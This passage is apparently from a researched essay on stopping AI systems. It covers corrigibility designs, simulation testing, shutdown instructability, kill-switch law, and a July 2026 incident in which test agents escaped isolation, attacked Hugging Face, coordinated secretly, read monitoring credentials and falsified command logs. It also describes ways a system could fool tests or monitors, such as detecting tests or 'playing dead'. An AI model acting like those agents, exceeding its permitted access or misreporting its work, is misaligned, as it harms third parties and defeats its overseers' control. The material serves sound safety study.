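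Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. He describes a grid world in which a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button that delays its shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If a short run brings in one coin, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins and the conventional agent 2. If a long run brought in 100 coins, the averages would be 50.5 and 100, and the neutral agent would still choose at random. Both agents would get the top score for usefulness, since each collects all it can in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues are aware that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness.

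Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases he will be better off if he has not paid his taxes. The man ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run. The agent can often do more good in a longer run, and Thorstad calls the good lost by ignoring this a safety tax. Thorstad doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify that loss.

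Neutrality makes an agent less useful only if the agent can influence how long it runs. If the company decides when the database agent starts and stops, a neutral agent still does as much as it can in the time allowed. The objection is stronger for an agent that is supposed to keep itself running, for example by renewing its own server contract. A neutral agent would not spend resources on that, even if its owners wanted it to.

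### Ranking deference above the task

Another design lets the agent keep its preferences but puts deference first. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), replaces the agent's single goal with five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. Deference: +1 if the agent waits for a person's approval, −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
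3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, otherwise −1.
4. Caution: a penalty for side effects that open or close off future options.
5. The task itself, with an upper limit on how much it can count.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference. If the task can gain or lose at most 10 points and the smallest penalty for a side effect is half a point, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval instead of acting raises the first score from −1 to +1, which is worth 146. The agent always waits because acting could gain it at most 145, made up of 84 from truthfulness, 41 from caution and 20 from the task.

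Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and to pursue the task within those limits. This holds even if the person is irrational or knows less than the agent, two cases in which the original game can give a machine reason to bypass her. He also allows for mistakes in the scores. The probability of a violation is at most

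*C* × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights and is about 3 in this example. If the total score is never off by more than 0.01 and the agent plans perfectly, the probability is at most 12 per cent. Wider gaps would lower it.

The scoring error here is the largest one in any situation, so Carey's worry applies again. If the deference score had the wrong sign, the total would be off by 146, and the formula's upper bound on the probability of a violation would be about 1,800, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The ranking protects people from mistakes in the task, which is valuable because the task is the most complicated part, but it doesn't protect them from a large mistake in the deference score.

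Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to new agents that the first one creates, which inherit its scores, but the conditions in the published workshop paper are very demanding. Each safety margin has to exceed 2*W*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value the agent places on a reward one round ahead, as a fraction of the same reward now, and *W* is more than 4.5 times the weight on caution. One of the margins is smaller than that weight, so γ has to be below a tenth. Such an agent barely plans ahead, so it would have little reason to avoid a later shutdown anyway. The bound on violations also grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

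The design also relies heavily on the person overseeing the agent, which waits for her approval before every action. If the database agent proposed 50,000 deletions and an engineer spent five seconds on each, she would need almost 70 hours. Nayebi's proof that people will benefit overall assumes that she refuses whenever she should expect a proposal to do more harm than a shutdown, and that an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. Uber's operator in Tempe shows how hard it is to stay that attentive. The agent has no self-stop because it loses points for switching itself off, so she alone must notice the emergency.

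The guarantee would also no longer hold if an attacker rewrote the agent's scores. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He says his framework is not a ready-made solution for today's language models, which have no separate scores to rank.

### Testing before the emergency

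Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University think that all this work on buttons starts too late. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, grant that a button might work as intended. Their objection is that its designers do not explain how anyone would know when to press it, and that a system may have done a lot of harm by the time its misconduct is obvious. They would keep the button as a backup and test the system continually while it works:

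1. At unpredictable times, a layer of software underneath the AI system makes a copy of it. The original keeps working.
2. The copy runs in a simulation that starts from the same sensor readings as the original.
3. A scenario generator confronts the copy with an ethically difficult situation to which it knows the right response.
4. If the copy responds well, the original carries on. If not, the layer freezes both, and a small separate program brings the original's equipment to an orderly halt.

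One of their examples is a rescue robot that earns rewards for reporting injured people and learns that it can earn more by injuring healthy people and reporting them. In the simulation, the copy would probably injure a simulated person, and the layer would then stop the real robot, ideally before it hurt anyone.

The last step is an override because the AI system cannot control the layer underneath. The other overrides rely on people to detect and judge problems, but this layer does both. It judges a choice the copy makes in a simulation, so it can act before any damage occurs.

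How much this helps depends on whether the test is independent of the fault. The layer runs separate code, so a fault in the AI system's goals or categories does not spread to it. But the simulation copies the original's sensor readings, so a thermometer stuck at 60 degrees would give both the same wrong reading. More importantly, the company's engineers write the rules that generate the scenarios and the right answers. They may not think to include relatives who share a surname and an address, or they may mark them as duplicates in the answer key. Either way, the copy would pass every test while the original does damage by treating such relatives as duplicates.

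More frequent testing cannot make up for this. If the designers foresaw only half of all possible faults, no number of tests will catch more than half. Even a foreseen fault can take many tests to find if it appears only in rare circumstances. If 1 scenario in 1,000 reveals it, 100 tests have about a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 3,000. Tests also cause false alarms. If a sound system fails 1 test in 10,000 by mistake, a test every minute will halt it about once a week.

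Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced the engine's pollution while the tests ran. An AI system that recognised the simulation might likewise behave well only while inside it. They would prefer systems with explicit rules that engineers can verify, and propose testing for the many systems that nobody can inspect this way.

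Even when a system passes a shutdown test honestly, the result applies only to the situations tested. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) asked when an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. They prove that if every agent whose choices are close enough to optimal shuts down within *N* steps on average, then agents twice as close to optimal will shut down within *N* + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar setting. For language models, they put a limit on how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change.

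The first result has an exception called "playing dead". An arbitrarily small change can add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave, and an agent that shut down reliably in the test may enter that state instead of shutting down. An operator who relied on the agent's own report might not notice the difference, but a meter on the server's power supply could show it.

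Testing is more independent when the scenarios come from people who did not design the system, or from records of failures elsewhere. A clerk who handles customer complaints knows that mothers and daughters can share an address. If she had written one of the scenarios and its answer, the test could have stopped the database agent before it deleted any real records.

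## Who decides that there is an emergency

An override works whatever the machine concludes, but a person has to use it. That person must notice the emergency, judge it to be one and accept the consequences of stopping. People can also be late or wrong. They often learn what a machine is doing from the machine itself, so its judgement still influences the decision.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

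Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what a machine has to do for people to keep control over whether it runs. In their model the machine acts first, and its actions may affect what the person learns. She then orders a shutdown or lets the machine continue. Finally the machine obeys or disobeys, and the outcome has some value *U* to her. The machine is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

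1. Obedience: it shuts down if she orders it to, even in situations where she would not normally give the order.
2. Vigilance: it ensures that she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, continuing would be worse on average than stopping.
3. Caution: shutting it down does no harm on average.

If *H* = 0 stands for a shutdown order and *S* = 0 for an actual shutdown, the conditions are:

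*P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

E[*U* | what she sees] < E[*U* if *S* = 0 | what she sees] ⇒ *H* = 0

E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0

The "do" means that the order is given regardless of what led up to it. *S* = 0 also requires that any other agents the machine has created stop. In the model, an order can shut the machine down directly, as pulling a plug does, so an override can secure obedience without the machine's agreement, but it does not secure vigilance or caution.

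Carey and Everitt prove that a machine meeting all three conditions does no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the person orders a stop and the machine obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The machine therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, which by the third condition does no harm.

Suppose that a night's work by the database agent is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if the agent deletes good records, and that a timely stop is worth 0. Suppose also that the agent would delete good records on one night in ten. If the engineer stops it on every bad night, the average value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she catches 95 per cent of the bad nights, the average falls to 4, and if she catches 90 per cent, it falls to −1. Carey and Everitt require vigilance with certainty because even a rare lapse can do great harm.

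The guarantee covers the average, not each emergency. If only one night in 1,000 went wrong, the average without any stops would be about 9. An engineer who could see none of the agent's work would then count as vigilant even if she never ordered a stop and so missed every bad night. Someone who always ordered a stop would also count as vigilant, but would get no work out of the agent. Better information lets the engineer stop the agent on bad nights without also stopping it on good ones.

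### How the machine's judgement comes back

The database agent could obey every order and still leave the engineer badly informed. Each morning it might report that it has removed 4,000 duplicates without an error. The report is accurate by the agent's own rule, but gives her no reason to stop the clean-up. To warn her, the agent would have to identify the lost records as important.

Carey and Everitt's own proposal has the same problem. Their algorithm pursues a task subject to the three conditions, and they prove that it works if at least one way of acting satisfies them. To apply it directly, designers would need the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both depend on what she values. If they had that function, they could tell the machine to maximise it and would need stop orders much less.

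Earlier designs do not solve this either. Causal indifference, a refinement of utility indifference, prepares a machine to obey a stop order without trying to influence whether one comes, but gives it no reason to inform people properly. Carey and Everitt suggest partial remedies, such as debates between AI advisers about a plan's merits, training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that inspect a model's internals to detect lies. They expect some existing methods to fall short of certainty.

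Constant supervision may also be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative, shutdown alignment, in which the machine shuts down whenever it should, with or without an order. Such a machine would stop itself with perfect reliability, but it would again be the one deciding when to stop. A chatbot could manipulate its user, do the opposite of what he asked and still be shutdown aligned, as long as it guessed correctly what he wanted. It would fail a user who wanted it to obey.

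### Three weeks in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes what its staff noticed and decided.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' part in the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's response, so the account of its staff's decisions comes largely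 from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
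| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of its experiments |
| 11 to 13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack has affected its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
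| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably behind the attack, and informs Hugging Face |

The stop came 22 days after the alert of 27 June and six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The first step of an emergency stop is to detect the problem, and on 27 June the staff did this when they noticed the activity and traced it to the right test. The second step is to decide whether it is an emergency, and they wrongly judged that it was not. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so some alarming activity was part of the test, which may have made the real danger harder to recognise.

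A stop in June might not have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that began after the restart, and OpenAI had already fixed the flaw it knew about. But it did not understand what the agents were doing together. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July, although another team had seen some of it in May. The company now says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

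The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible either when it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs showed no connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection a day later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and each company held part of the evidence for several days.

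OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs within about five and a half hours of receiving the 19 July alert. That is quick for a human investigation but slow compared with the agents, which in that time read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If agents can reach the tool meant to reveal their behaviour, the people who rely on it may stop receiving alerts.

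The agents had evidence that would have justified a stop. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but that this very rarely deterred them. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. An agent can therefore make the judgement that people need without stopping or telling anyone.

Agents also falsified part of the record of their own commands in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. But a false record can mislead a human reader even if it was meant for the scorer.

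A separate automated reviewer could help. The tests ran without the review system that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. OpenAI later ran that system on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. However, flagging runs already known to be bad is easier than picking them out from ordinary tests of hacking ability, which look similar.

### What the rules count as an emergency

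A rule can specify in advance what calls for a stop, so that the person on call has less to judge. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, however, leaves the judgement to the overseer. Once it applies, providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must make it possible for overseers to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The provision sets no threshold of harm, so an overseer can act as soon as something seems wrong. Article 14 also calls for overseers to be able to detect anomalies and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, which resembles Carey and Everitt's vigilance.

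In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

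The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
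- people lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second kind requires the harm to have happened already. The others can occur before any harm, but the Secretary still has to determine that the misconduct has taken place. A "credible risk" of an incident is not enough for an order. The bill mentions such a risk only where it directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have staged responses, from slowing a system down to shutting it off.

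OpenAI's plans since the incident include earlier triggers for escalation. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also intends to clarify who may pause or end a run.

| Rule | Who decides | What triggers a stop or escalation | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer | The overseer's own judgement | Either |
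| AI Kill Switch Act, damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | After |
| AI Kill Switch Act, other incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | Interference with a shutdown, concealment or loss of control | After the misconduct, possibly before harm |
| OpenAI's planned protocol | OpenAI's staff | Warning signs such as unauthorised coordination | Before, if staff notice the signs |

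OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised coordination by 27 June, so a rule of this kind could have sent the case to someone more senior that day. Whether the run would then have stopped depends on the severity level staff assigned to it.

Other American policymakers are working on kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues cite Senate bill S. 5417 and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September 2026. They note that some of the proposals would let officials order a stop.

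Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the sponsors' bill as addressing the problems behind the Hugging Face incident. The bill may not cover that incident, because it applies only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one arose during ExploitGym, a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company shows the environment was not controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still argue that the exemption applies. The question matters beyond this case, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

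The bill probably would not have ended the attack sooner even if it had covered the incident. It would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August. The bill would let the government act on an emergency, but the government would still have to hear about it from the company or a victim.

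### Why people may hesitate

Even people who recognise a possible emergency may not want to stop the system. The threshold rule includes the full loss from both kinds of error, but the person deciding may bear most of the loss from a false alarm and little of the loss from a missed emergency. With full losses of 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a missed emergency, the threshold was 0.1 per cent. A company that bears all of the first loss but only a tenth of the second will wait until the chance of an emergency is about 1 per cent. An employee who expects a penalty of 1 for a needless stop and 10 for a missed emergency will wait until it is about 9 per cent.

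Fines can change this calculation. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* lists the bill's maximum penalties as $2 million a day for failing to maintain a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. These fines would make it expensive to ignore the government, but they would not penalise a company for failing to use its own switch before an order arrived.

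A broad stop also affects people who have nothing to do with the emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The government had acted on a sign of danger, as an early trigger requires. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

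The more people depend on a system, the harder it becomes to stop. Carey and Everitt's third condition is meant to rule out a system that obeys every order to stop but makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to give one. They mention a system that runs an electricity network as an example. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the same concern by directing the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version. An operator with a working backup loses less by stopping, so it can justify acting on weaker evidence.

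### No single switch

Critics of kill switches object that there is often no single thing to switch off. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation able to stop an AI system may be neither its developer nor its owner. Even inside one company, a shutdown can take many steps. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the related family of research models was shut down. On 25 July it halted training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

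Some systems are also beyond the operator's reach. If an agent has passed its work to agents elsewhere, switching off the original does not stop them. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover someone who runs a powerful model at home for personal use. But when updating which companies and systems the law covers, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

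But a stop can be useful even if it works only in some places. A company that sells access to a model can block a malicious user's account, and Hugging Face could shut the agents out without controlling the models behind them. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's server they were using. These measures protected only the places where people applied them, and OpenAI's agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems. Still, the runs that drove the attack were OpenAI's, and it could have ended them at any point without a worldwide switch.

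Local stops can work even when nobody intends them to. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was. It was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face for another eight days. By the time Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July, much of the activity had died down.
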